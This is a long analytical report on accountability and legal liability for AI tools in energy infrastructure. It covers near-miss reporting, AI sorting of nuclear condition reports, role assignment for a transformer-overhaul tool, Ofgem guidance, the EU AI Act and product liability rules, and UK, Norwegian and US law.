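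Laws that require companies to report serious incidents won't cover the errors that somebody corrected in time. Companies can learn from these errors before they do any damage, but the lack of damage also means that nothing prompts an investigation. Companies therefore need to define an AI near miss. A workable definition would be a wrong or missing output that could have caused harm or removed a safety margin if nobody had corrected it. The definition can't include every wrong output, because almost every demand forecast is slightly wrong.

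Suppose a grid company keeps 500 megawatts of generation in reserve. If a demand forecast is 300 megawatts too low, the reserve covers the difference, and the company can record an ordinary forecast error. If the forecast is 700 megawatts too low and an operator notices in time to arrange more supply, that is a near miss. The company should also count it as a near miss when nobody noticed but demand happened to fall, because demand may not fall the next time.

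The definition of a reportable AI error shouldn't require proof that the AI caused the problem, since the person filling in the form rarely knows whether it did. Every incident form could ask whether an AI output influenced anyone's decision, with "don't know" as a possible answer. The number of reported near misses will probably rise in the first year as people learn to report them. If a manager treats this rise as a decline in safety, people will soon report fewer near misses.

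### When AI sorts the reports

If reporting works, a company gets more reports than its engineers have time to review. A single nuclear plant can generate 10,000 to 20,000 a year, according to *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%* by Jensen Hughes, an engineering firm that is developing a system to do this. An engineer has to check each report for a failure that matters to safety. Reuters Events puts the cost of handling these reports at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

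The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built a tool called MIRACLE to do some of this work. It classifies condition reports by importance, using their fields, including the free text, and what it learned from earlier reports. It can also look for patterns in unlabelled reports. Ahmad Al Rashdan, who leads the work, told Reuters Events that his team had tested the tool against people and that it "outperformed the human every time". This is the developer's own claim, and the article gives no details of the test, including who decided the right answers. If they came from earlier classifications by staff, the tool may only have been better at reproducing the plant's habits.

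Nuclearn, an American company, sells a similar product, CAP AI, which sorts condition reports and sends them to the right people. In *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, SJF Ventures, an investment firm that partly owns Nuclearn after joining a 10.5 million dollar funding round, says that the company's tools automatically handled 87 per cent of more than 38,000 condition reports "in one case". SJF names no plant and describes no method, and the figure covers both CAP AI and a tool that helps plants apply an NRC rule on maintenance. No independent evaluation supports the claim.

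SJF adds that the tools saved engineers more than 5,600 hours. That is about ten minutes for each of some 33,000 automated reports, which is plausible. But Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* bases its own estimate on automating about 50 per cent of 40 reports a day, at 15 minutes each, which would save about five hours a day. That is still worthwhile, and 50 per cent is a more sensible starting point for another plant than the 87 per cent.

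The claimed accuracy of 99.95 per cent does not show how well the tool catches serious failures. If 19 of 38,000 reports described a serious failure, a program that filed every report as harmless would also be 99.95 per cent accurate while missing all 19. Plant managers need to know what share of the serious reports the tool catches, which SJF does not mention.

It also matters what the tool automates. If it sends a report about a noisy pump to the pump team, someone still reads the report, but if it files the report as needing no action, perhaps nobody will. A tool that filters which reports people read can affect safety without controlling any equipment, even if AI is kept out of safety-related functions, as Craig Primer, who directs plant modernisation research at the laboratory, told Reuters Events it would be.

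The reports most at risk of being missed are weak signals, which look trivial until someone connects them. At Davis-Besse, one clogged filter was a nuisance, and only repeated clogging pointed to corrosion. Jensen Hughes is developing its system from records of how employees classified earlier reports. A model that learned from Davis-Besse's staff might well have classified each report of a clogged filter as routine. A person reading the same report might have remembered last week's, or mentioned it to a colleague who had just cleaned boric acid off an air cooler.

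People miss weak signals too, especially when they have 40 reports to read, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. If a tool really handled 87 per cent of them, staff would have about five left and could read them properly. A model that searches several years of reports for similar wording might also find a pattern that no one on the current shift remembers. The gain in safety depends on whether the plant uses some of the saved time to look for such patterns or cuts the staff who would have looked.

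A plant could have people read a random sample of the reports the tool has filed, but if they read 300 out of 33,000 and found nothing wrong, up to about 330 could still be misfiled. A harder test would be to give the tool reports that staff wrote in the months before a known failure, after leaving them out of its training data, and count how many it passes to a person. The plant could also have people read every report about safety equipment, and let anyone who writes a report ask for a human reader.

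Reports of AI errors need the same treatment. They are a new kind of report, so a sorting model's training data will contain few or none, and the model could easily file them under the equipment involved. A fixed rule can prevent this by sending every report that mentions an AI output to a person, including complaints about the sorting tool itself.

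## Who inside the company should answer for an AI system?

A person who reads a report of an AI error can do little about it without the power to correct or suspend the tool. The manager who bought the tool, the engineers who use it and the vendor that built it could each assume that someone else has that power. The company can avoid this by deciding who answers for what before it buys the tool.

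Suppose a grid company with 400 large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, is considering a tool that recommends when to take each one out of service for an overhaul. The tool uses load, temperature and the gases dissolved in the insulating oil, which can reveal that a transformer is overheating inside. If it recommends an overhaul too late, the transformer may fail and catch fire. If it recommends one too early, neighbouring transformers have to carry the extra load unnecessarily, and a fault during that time could cut off customers.

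### From purchase to retirement

The head of asset management wants the tool, so she becomes its system owner. She first has to decide whether the job needs AI. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) encourages companies to compare AI with conventional technology and to plan for the system's whole life, including its removal. She needs to know how well the company's fixed overhaul intervals work now, and which kinds of transformer the vendor's model was trained on. She puts her case in writing, including the alternatives she rejected. The board, or a committee it appoints, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Its members need to know the consequences of the model's worst credible mistake and what would limit the damage, but they don't have to understand the model in detail.

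The engineering authority is the senior engineer, or small group of engineers, who decides what is technically fit for the network. Here it is the chief engineer, who doesn't report to the system owner or share her savings target. Before any tests, he decides what the tool may influence and writes down what result will count as a pass, because a disappointing result can look acceptable once the company has spent money on the tool. He might let the tool bring an overhaul forward by itself, but require a fresh oil sample before anyone postpones an overhaul on its advice.

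The system owner's team then tests the tool on records of past failures that the vendor has never seen. If one transformer in 200 fails each year, the company has about 20 such records from the last decade. A tool that flags 17 of the 20 has a catch rate of 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 62 to 97 per cent. The chief engineer has to use this limited evidence to decide whether to release the tool, and for which transformers. He signs a release that records the results and the limits on the tool's use.

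Once the tool is in use, two people assess each recommendation. A maintenance engineer on the system owner's team judges whether the transformer is deteriorating, and the control room operator judges whether the grid can spare it that day. The judgments are separate because the operator can't check the oil at night and the engineer may not know that a power line failed an hour ago. Both record their decisions and reasons. The system owner compares the recommendations with what technicians find when they open the transformers, and suspends the tool if the two stop matching.

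Two years later, the vendor offers a retrained model that flags 18 of the 20 past failures. The new model may have caught all three failures that the old one missed but missed two that the old one caught. If those two were failures of the same transformer design, the company would be less safe wherever it still uses that design, so the chief engineer needs the results case by case. He also needs to know whether the vendor has received the 20 records since the first test, because a model trained on them could pass without being any better. If he approves the new version, he records what changed and how to return to the old one.

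Before retiring the tool, the system owner has to find out whether her engineers can still plan overhauls without it. Ofgem mentions loss of skills as a possible unintended consequence of introducing AI. She also has to keep the records after the tool is retired. If the company postpones an overhaul on the tool's advice in 2027 and the transformer fails in 2031, investigators will want to know why the company waited. She should keep the records at least until technicians have inspected every transformer whose overhaul the company delayed.

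| Role | Decides | Needs to know | Leaves as a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | How much risk from the tool to accept | The worst credible error and what would limit the damage | Minutes and the reports behind the decision |
| System owner | Whether to propose, suspend or retire the tool | How recommendations compare with what technicians find | The case for buying it, regular results, the reason for retiring it |
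| Engineering authority | What the tool may influence, and whether each version is fit for use | Test results case by case | The pass mark, limits on use and signed releases |
| Operator | Whether the grid can spare the transformer today | The state of the grid and the urgency of the overhaul | A log entry with the decision and reason |
| Vendor | How to build and update the model, but not when the company adopts an update | How the customer uses the tool, and faults found elsewhere | Version history, test results and fault notices |

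Each role inside the company needs a named holder, and a successor when that person changes jobs. Otherwise the tool could still be making recommendations years after the manager who argued for it has left.

### Is the assignment fair?

A company assigns responsibility fairly if the person responsible has the information, time, competence and power to act. Ofgem similarly says that people who make decisions about AI should have appropriate skills, knowledge, tools and authority, but it does not mention time.

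Suppose the transformer tool makes 30 recommendations a month and a proper check takes three hours. Checking them all would take 90 hours, more than half of one engineer's working month. If the company rosters the maintenance engineer for 15 hours of checks a month, she can complete only five. The company can't fairly hold her responsible for the other 25, even if her job description covers them.

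People could also misuse the test as an excuse. A board that never asked about the tool lacks information, but it could have asked. A missing condition should count in someone's favour only if they couldn't reasonably have fixed it or raised the problem with someone who could. The test is more useful before an incident, when the company can still give the engineer more hours or move the duty to someone else.

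### What Ofgem expects

Ofgem holds companies accountable for the consequences of their use of AI, within the organisation and for its users. It warns licence holders that a breach of their obligations is no less serious because AI led to it. It expects the board to delegate responsibilities and to oversee AI directly or through a committee. Ofgem suggests appointing board members with expertise in responsible AI or training members in it, and giving the board regular information on performance, risks and the shortcomings of models.

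Ofgem also calls for "robust independent challenge", which can come from the board or from effective management. In the transformer example, the chief engineer provides it, but only because he gains nothing if the tool goes into service. Ofgem's requirement is broad enough that a company could claim to meet it by having the system owner's director review her proposal, even if the director has promised the same savings.

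Users should also have a way to escalate AI decisions that seem incorrect, biased or opaque. Ofgem doesn't specify who should receive these complaints or how fast they should respond. If the maintenance engineer could complain only to the system owner, the owner would be judging her own purchase. It would be better to send the complaint to the chief engineer, and nobody should postpone the transformer's overhaul on the tool's advice until he has replied.

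All of this is good practice that supplements the existing rules. Ofgem prefers to set outcomes because detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. The drawback is that a company can draw up a convincing chart of roles that nobody follows. Ofgem is still collecting evidence on what companies do in practice. In June 2026 it asked them how they make sure their AI systems operate safely, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026).

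Ofgem also runs the AI Reg Lab, in which companies test real or hypothetical uses of AI against its rules and guidance with a panel of experts. The July 2026 session dealt with AI that supports investment decisions, which would include whether to replace or overhaul a transformer. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises six lessons from the session. Participants agreed that people must remain accountable for these decisions, and concluded that companies shouldn't rely on a recommendation for a major investment if they can't explain or challenge it. They wanted governance to cover both the model's performance and how people review, challenge and approve its recommendations. The other lessons concerned data quality, closer oversight of riskier uses, and staff with the skills and confidence to question outputs.

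These are the participants' views, which Ofgem says are not its own regulatory positions. The emphasis on challenge is sound, but the emphasis on explanation needs more caution because explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations in some experiments. An investment committee that receives a clear explanation for replacing a transformer still needs someone to look for evidence against replacing it.

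### More autonomy, less clarity

The British government published Lucy Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review, on 8 September 2026. Yu, the government's AI champion for clean energy, makes recommendations in four areas, including clear governance for increasingly autonomous systems. She had gathered more than 80 survey responses and held four roundtables and over 40 expert interviews by June, according to her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026).

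One of her proposals would make someone in the company answer for a harder decision. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that she wants continuing assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. Companies would then spend less on preparing for fixed worst cases. A fixed rule lets an operator refuse to release a transformer because the grid couldn't survive one more failure, but under a risk-based approach the operator may have to release it because a model rates that failure as very unlikely. The board and the engineering authority should decide how unlikely a failure must be for the company to accept the risk, well before the operator's shift.

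Yu also recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. It could supply expertise that a small company lacks. But even if a tool did well in the centre's tests, the company would still have to decide whether the tool suits its own transformers.

The UK government hasn't yet decided what to do with Yu's review, but plans to respond to it in a later strategy. In its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the government asks how control and accountability would shift if highly autonomous agents ran much of the energy system. It is taking evidence until 6 November 2026.

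### Should the operator have the final say?

NERC's 2024 white paper gives grid operators the final say over an AI tool's recommendations. The operator sees the live state of the grid, and in an emergency it should already be clear who is in charge. Jan Tore Ludvigsen of Equinor objects that suppliers can use human monitoring to pass responsibility to the user.

Ludvigsen told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal that he was very positive about the European Union's requirement that people monitor AI systems and be able to intervene. But he argues that people monitor too poorly for a supplier to treat their presence as proof of safety.

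NERC's position and Ludvigsen's are compatible if the company separates the power to refuse from the duty to detect errors. The operator can refuse any planned outage because of the state of the grid. She shouldn't also have to detect a mistake in the tool's reading of oil she has never seen. If the tool wrongly rates a transformer as healthy and the transformer fails on her shift, the failure isn't her fault just because she had the final say. Without this distinction, she could become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system she had little control over.

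Each refusal also needs a follow-up. An operator on a busy grid might have a good reason to refuse the same outage five weeks running, while the transformer gets worse. The company could require her to report each refusal to the maintenance engineer and, after the second refusal, have the chief engineer take over. He could then reduce the load on the transformer or arrange other supplies so that the overhaul can go ahead.

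The final say means less when there are too many decisions for anyone to consider. According to the UK government, the number of balancing instructions issued by the control room of Britain's National Energy System Operator rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. If that is a monthly total, it averages one every 13 seconds. These instructions don't all come from AI, and several people share the work, but no one could weigh each one carefully. When software acts that fast, the important human decision is what limits to set on it. The engineering authority sets those limits in advance and should answer for them, while the operator should answer for whether she presses the stop button when she has a clear reason to.

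### Does a company need an AI officer?

In its December 2024 consultation draft, Ofgem expected organisations to "designate an AI officer" to oversee their use of AI. Two months later, the industry's trade association, Energy UK, cited this as an example of overly prescriptive wording in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025). Some of its members thought such detail implied one way of running a firm and might not suit every business. Energy UK wanted the draft to say that consideration "could be" given to Ofgem's suggestions. In the second edition, Ofgem says only that companies should consider the benefits of designating such a person.

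Energy UK represents the companies that would have had to pay for the post, but its objection makes sense for a small supplier whose only AI tool drafts replies to customers. By contrast, a large operator with 150 tools, like Equinor, could lose track of some and so fail to assign them owners.

An officer couldn't answer for the outputs of 150 tools, though. With 220 working days a year, he would have about a day and a half for each, and he would probably know less about transformers than the chief engineer. Other managers might also treat AI as his problem. He can fairly answer for keeping the register complete and checking that every tool has an owner, a valid release and a working route for complaints. He needs the authority to suspend a tool that has no owner. In a small company, an existing compliance manager could do this in a few days a year.

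A precise job description would also protect the officer. The law firm SHMA (2026) thinks the government's April 2026 review of Ofgem points to more accountability for individuals as well as organisations. Few sensible people would take a post that made them answerable for every model in the company. Ofgem was right not to require the same post everywhere, but a company with dozens of AI tools would be unwise to leave the job undone.

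### What the vendor knows

Ofgem states that a company can't outsource responsibility or accountability for safety, though it recognises that companies may have little influence over an AI system's design and depend heavily on what its developer tells them. A grid company therefore answers for a model even though the vendor may know its weaknesses much better. A contract can make the vendor pay for some of the damage, but the system owner still has to explain to the board why the company relied on the tool.

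Ofgem wants contracts to allocate risks and liability clearly, and suggests they cover matters such as testing and incident reporting. Users should be able to find out how a system can fail and how to recognise misleading results. But Ofgem's advice on suppliers doesn't specifically mention advance notice of model changes or access to logs, so the company has to ask for both.

Notice of model changes matters most when the vendor runs the model on its own servers, because the vendor could replace it overnight. The chief engineer's signed release would then apply to a version no longer in use. The contract could require 30 days' notice, a chance to run the company's own test cases, and continued access to the old version until the chief engineer approves the new one. The vendor could install an urgent security fix at once and tell the company the same day, and the company would stop postponing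 overhauls on the tool's advice until it had repeated the tests.

The company also needs its own copy of the logs, in a format it can read without the vendor's software. After a transformer fire, the vendor may be out of business or in a legal dispute with the company, and may not help it read them.

Known faults are the strongest reason to insist on disclosure. Suppose a fault appears about once in ten years at each company, and 20 companies use the model. If customers report these cases, the vendor will hear of one about every six months. If the vendor has no duty to pass this on, each other company might wait years to discover the same fault, possibly when a transformer fails. The contract should require the vendor to warn every customer within a few days of confirming a fault that could affect safety.

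Vendors have reasons to resist disclosing faults. A fault notice may invite claims for compensation and embarrass the customer that found the fault. Some will say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but Ofgem doesn't think transparency necessarily requires a company to reveal its code or datasets, and the chief engineer rarely needs either. He needs to know, for example, that the model underestimates the danger in transformers whose oil was recently replaced. The vendor can tell him that without revealing the code or naming another customer.

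A small grid company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It could negotiate jointly with other buyers or limit what it uses the tool for. If the vendor won't give notice of changes, the chief engineer can still consider extra inspections based on the tool's output, but he shouldn't let anyone postpone an overhaul because of it.

Contracts can't help where the company has no choice of supplier. Energy UK points out that licence holders rely on the bodies that manage the industry's shared codes, but have no say in how those bodies use AI. An AI failure at one of these bodies could seriously affect licence holders. Energy UK wants licensed code managers held to similar standards. Its case here is strong, because licence holders have neither the information nor the power to prevent the error.

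## Who is legally liable when an AI system contributes to harm?

A company can decide who is accountable for an AI tool and agree with the vendor on who pays for the tool's mistakes, but neither arrangement binds an injured worker or a prosecutor. Four kinds of law can apply to the same accident.

Safety regulation sets requirements for how a company runs its plant, and a regulator can enforce them before anyone gets hurt. These requirements usually apply to the duty holder, the company that holds the licence or operates the installation. Criminal law punishes the most serious failures. Compensation law gives money to people who have been harmed, and contracts determine which company ultimately bears the cost. An AI system can't be a defendant under any of these because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

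Civil claims can cost a company far more than criminal fines. After a worn part on one of its power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire in California, the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and paid a criminal fine of about $3.5 million. It settled with the victims of that fire and several other fires for $13.5 billion. AI played no part in the Camp Fire, but a company that considers only the possible fines for an AI error could similarly underestimate how much it might have to pay.

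### Which energy systems are high-risk in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a safety regulation that places most of its detailed duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops an AI system or places it on the market, and a deployer uses it. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of gas, heating and electricity. Oil is not on that list, so an AI leak detector on an oil pipeline like Enbridge's would not fall into this category, though it could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

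The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Omnibus, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant only to improve efficiency or convenience doesn't have a safety purpose. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the consequences of a failure can make a system a safety component even if nobody designed it for safety.

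According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls into this category only if the authorities have designated its deployer a "critical entity". The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but fall outside these rules at a small local one. The vendor may not know which kind of company it is selling to, because the buyer doesn't have to disclose its designation and can instead require compliance in the purchase documents.

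European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, gives an idea of where the line falls.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Directly protects a site's perimeter with cameras, radar or drones | Yes |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage, so that staff can switch loads | No |
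| Forecasts electricity demand, while other systems handle safety | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals | No |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |

The anomaly detector and the outage warning both inform a person who then decides, so it is hard to see why only the detector is high-risk. The Commission reasons that the warning is one precaution among several, and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks omission errors, like those that followed when FirstEnergy's alarms failed. A false warning can also do harm if it leads an operator to disconnect a healthy line.

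The Commission's treatment of the imbalance forecast is even odder. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability, but classifies the system as low enough in risk because the link to any harm is indirect. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers any component whose failure endangers people.

Companies can't rely on these examples in court. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also published the draft in May, before the new definition became law in July.

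### The delay, and who escapes it altogether

The high-risk duties for energy supply were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were both late. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. AI requirements for machinery, which can include a gas compressor, will come through the EU's separate machinery law by the same date.

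Some systems will escape the duties for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can go on selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A grid company could buy a tool in 2030 that is exempt because another customer bought it in 2027. (Public authorities that use such systems have to comply by August 2030.)

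A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Vendors therefore have a reason to leave an old model alone, even when it drifts and needs retraining. Disputes over whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change could be expensive.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their outputs and stop them. Providers must also enable the people in charge to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students did little better when they knew they had to check.

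Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably argue that an engineer who has 15 hours to do 90 hours of checks lacks support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

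Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for failures that develop slowly, such as a transformer that fails years after an overhaul was postponed.

A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities will usually enforce the duties in the energy sector. The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of some systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but this does not apply to critical infrastructure.

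The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers ordinary AI as well as high-risk systems. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have had to help staff develop that knowledge, but the law explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level.

### Reporting a serious incident

The provider has the main duty to report serious incidents. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must notify the authorities as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must do so within 15 days of when it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a possible death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.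 A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on serious incident reports, quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and "irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. Irreversibility is a strange test for a blackout because power is nearly always restored.

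Energy companies may have to report very little under Article 73. According to *Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission proposes to apply this exception to critical infrastructure covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

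This could leave a gap because NIS2 concerns events that compromise data or the services of computer systems, and a bad recommendation from a working model may not qualify. The exception also refers to providers, while the company with the NIS2 duty is often the deployer. If the final guidance doesn't resolve this, a vendor and a grid company could each conclude that the other's rules apply.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 of the Act, but it did postpone the classification of high-risk systems, on which Article 73 depends. In practice, energy companies should have nothing to report under the article before December 2027.

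### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which replaces a 1985 law, gives injured people a right to compensation that the AI Act does not. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. Software now counts as a product, including software that runs on the vendor's own servers. A company that develops a tool for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which matters to energy companies that build AI in-house.

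A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several details of this test bear on AI tools:

- A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by adding a warning to it.
- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine.
- If a product can learn after its sale, the manufacturer remains liable for harmful behaviour it learns.
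- A product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, can be defective because it fails to do so.

A vendor has a weak defence if it argues that an operator should have caught the error, because it is easy to foresee that operators will miss some errors. The same reasoning should apply when a gas leak detector fails to signal a leak. A vendor's later release of a better model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

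The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be very hard for a worker who has never seen the model, so the directive makes it easier. Once the worker has shown the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence in a form the worker can understand. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. If the vendor refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

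The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example by lacking a log that the law required. Whether the AI Act classifies a tool as high-risk therefore also affects liability. If an outage-warning tool is not high-risk, the Act's requirements on logging and oversight don't apply to it, and the worker can't use a breach of them to establish a defect.

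Even after disclosure, the evidence is sometimes too complex for the worker to prove a defect or its link to the damage. The directive gives machine learning as an example. The court then presumes the defect or the link if the worker shows that it is likely, and the worker doesn't have to explain how the model works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The vendor also can't reduce what it owes the worker by blaming somebody else. If a defective tool and a careless control room operator together cause an injury, the vendor is liable for the full amount and has to pursue the operator's employer separately under national law. The court can reduce the sum only if the worker was at fault, and a contract can't limit the worker's claim.

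As the manufacturer, the vendor can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless it came from software, updates or a lack of safety updates under the vendor's control. The vendor can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If an energy company substantially modifies the model without the vendor's involvement and puts it back into service, the company may count as the manufacturer. A company that retrains a purchased model on its own data could take on the vendor's liability this way.

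The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It excludes property used exclusively for business, and only individuals can claim, so a factory that loses a day's production cannot claim compensation under it. Claims generally expire ten years after the manufacturer first sold the product, although a substantial modification starts a new period.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 law still covers earlier products. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national governments to write the new rules into their own law. An injured person can't sue a private company under a directive, so if her country misses the deadline, she has to rely on existing national law. Judges must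 read that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

National versions will also differ in places, since governments may abolish the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, at least for certain types of product. Workers hurt by the same hidden flaw could then win their claims in one country but not in another.

The directive mainly helps people with claims against manufacturers. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, including against companies that only used an AI system. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a claim against a careless deployer still depends on each country's ordinary law.

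### Britain: general duties and a reversed burden of proof

Britain has no separate liability law for AI in energy, and Ofgem considers the existing framework appropriate.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 judgment, this phrase has meant that a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a second sensor costing £20,000 would make a pump model much safer, and a failure could kill someone, the company would struggle to justify leaving the sensor out. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

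A court can impose an unlimited fine. It can also convict a director who consented to the offence or whose neglect contributed to it. Workers have their own duty to take reasonable care, so a control room operator who approves an AI recommendation without properly checking it could in theory be prosecuted, though a prosecutor would have to show that she was careless rather than overloaded.

Suppliers can also be convicted. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London overflowed and exploded because its gauge had stuck and a separate high-level switch did not work. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but its users hadn't understood this. In 2010 a court fined the oil company Total £3.6 million. It also convicted the firm that made the switch and the one that installed it, and fined them £1,000 each. A vendor that doesn't explain how its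 AI tool can fail is in a similar position to the switch maker, although it isn't clear that the Act's specific duties on manufacturers, which cover equipment for use at work, extend to software sold by itself.

Stricter rules apply where an accident could be catastrophic. Operators of large onshore sites that store dangerous substances must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. An offshore operator needs an accepted safety case, a document showing how it controls the main dangers, before it can start production. If AI takes over part of a safety function, the operator must show that the safety case is still valid. Employers and site operators must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous events, whether or not AI was involved.

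If somebody dies, prosecutors can charge the company with corporate manslaughter. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, they must prove that the company grossly breached a duty of care and that the way senior managers organised the work was a substantial part of the breach. The jury may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the company encouraged the failure. Evidence that managers punished staff for overriding the AI system, or rewarded planners for accepting its recommendations quickly, could help convict the company.

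To get compensation, an injured worker has to prove negligence by his employer or someone else, because he can't sue for a breach of the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Britain's product liability law still follows the EU's 1985 directive, and it's doubtful whether software by itself counts as a product under it. A vendor can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but it can limit its liability for other losses if the limit is reasonable.

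### Norway: the operator answers for its suppliers

Norwegian petroleum law makes the operator of a field responsible for safety and requires it to ensure that its contractors follow the rules. Havtil therefore addressed its order on automated drilling to Vår Energi, not to the systems' suppliers.

Havtil's 2025 letter to companies, *Follow up of artificial intelligence and safety*, explains what existing regulations mean for AI. The rules set goals without specifying a technology, so Havtil considers them equally applicable to AI. For example, where the law requires a fire detection or emergency shutdown system to be independent of other systems, it must stay independent if it contains AI. A company that uses AI in a safety barrier must meet the same reliability standard as with any other technology.

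Under the rules, users must be able to monitor and control a safety-related AI system effectively at all times, which includes having enough staff. They must practise using it, and employee representatives must have a say in its introduction. Tests must cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation. The letter also recommends the precautionary principle because little is known about AI-related incidents.

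Existing rules can be hard to apply to AI even if their wording covers it. In Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*, the regulator's director, Anne Myhrvold, acknowledges that the regulations may lack references to good standards for AI. An operator may know that its model must be reliable but have no agreed test to show that it is.

For oil pollution, Norway's Petroleum Act makes the licence holders pay regardless of fault. People who suffer damage can't sue the contractors or equipment suppliers. The licence holders can recover the money from a supplier only if the supplier acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

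### The United States: federal penalties, state lawsuits

FirstEnergy paid no penalty for breaking NERC's standards in 2003 because the standards were voluntary until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. NERC keeps a register of the companies that own, run or use the high-voltage grid, and a registered company can face a penalty of more than a million dollars a day for each violation.

The company pays even when one employee made the mistake. In 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light switched off backup protection while looking for a fault, and the resulting blackout affected much of southern Florida. The company agreed to pay $25 million. Relying on an AI recommendation would be no better an excuse than relying on an engineer, because the standards apply to the registered company, not its software vendor.

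In nuclear power, the plant's licence holder has the primary responsibility for safety. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also licenses individual control room operators, and only they may work a reactor's controls, although approved automatic systems can shut it down. The NRC can suspend an operator's licence or penalise deliberate misconduct. A nuclear operator who follows a wrong AI recommendation therefore has more to lose personally than a gas plant operator.

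A nuclear vendor that supplies a safety-related component must itself tell the NRC about any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. This duty probably doesn't apply to tools that only search documents or sort reports. The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under the executive order of May 2025, so some of these details may change.

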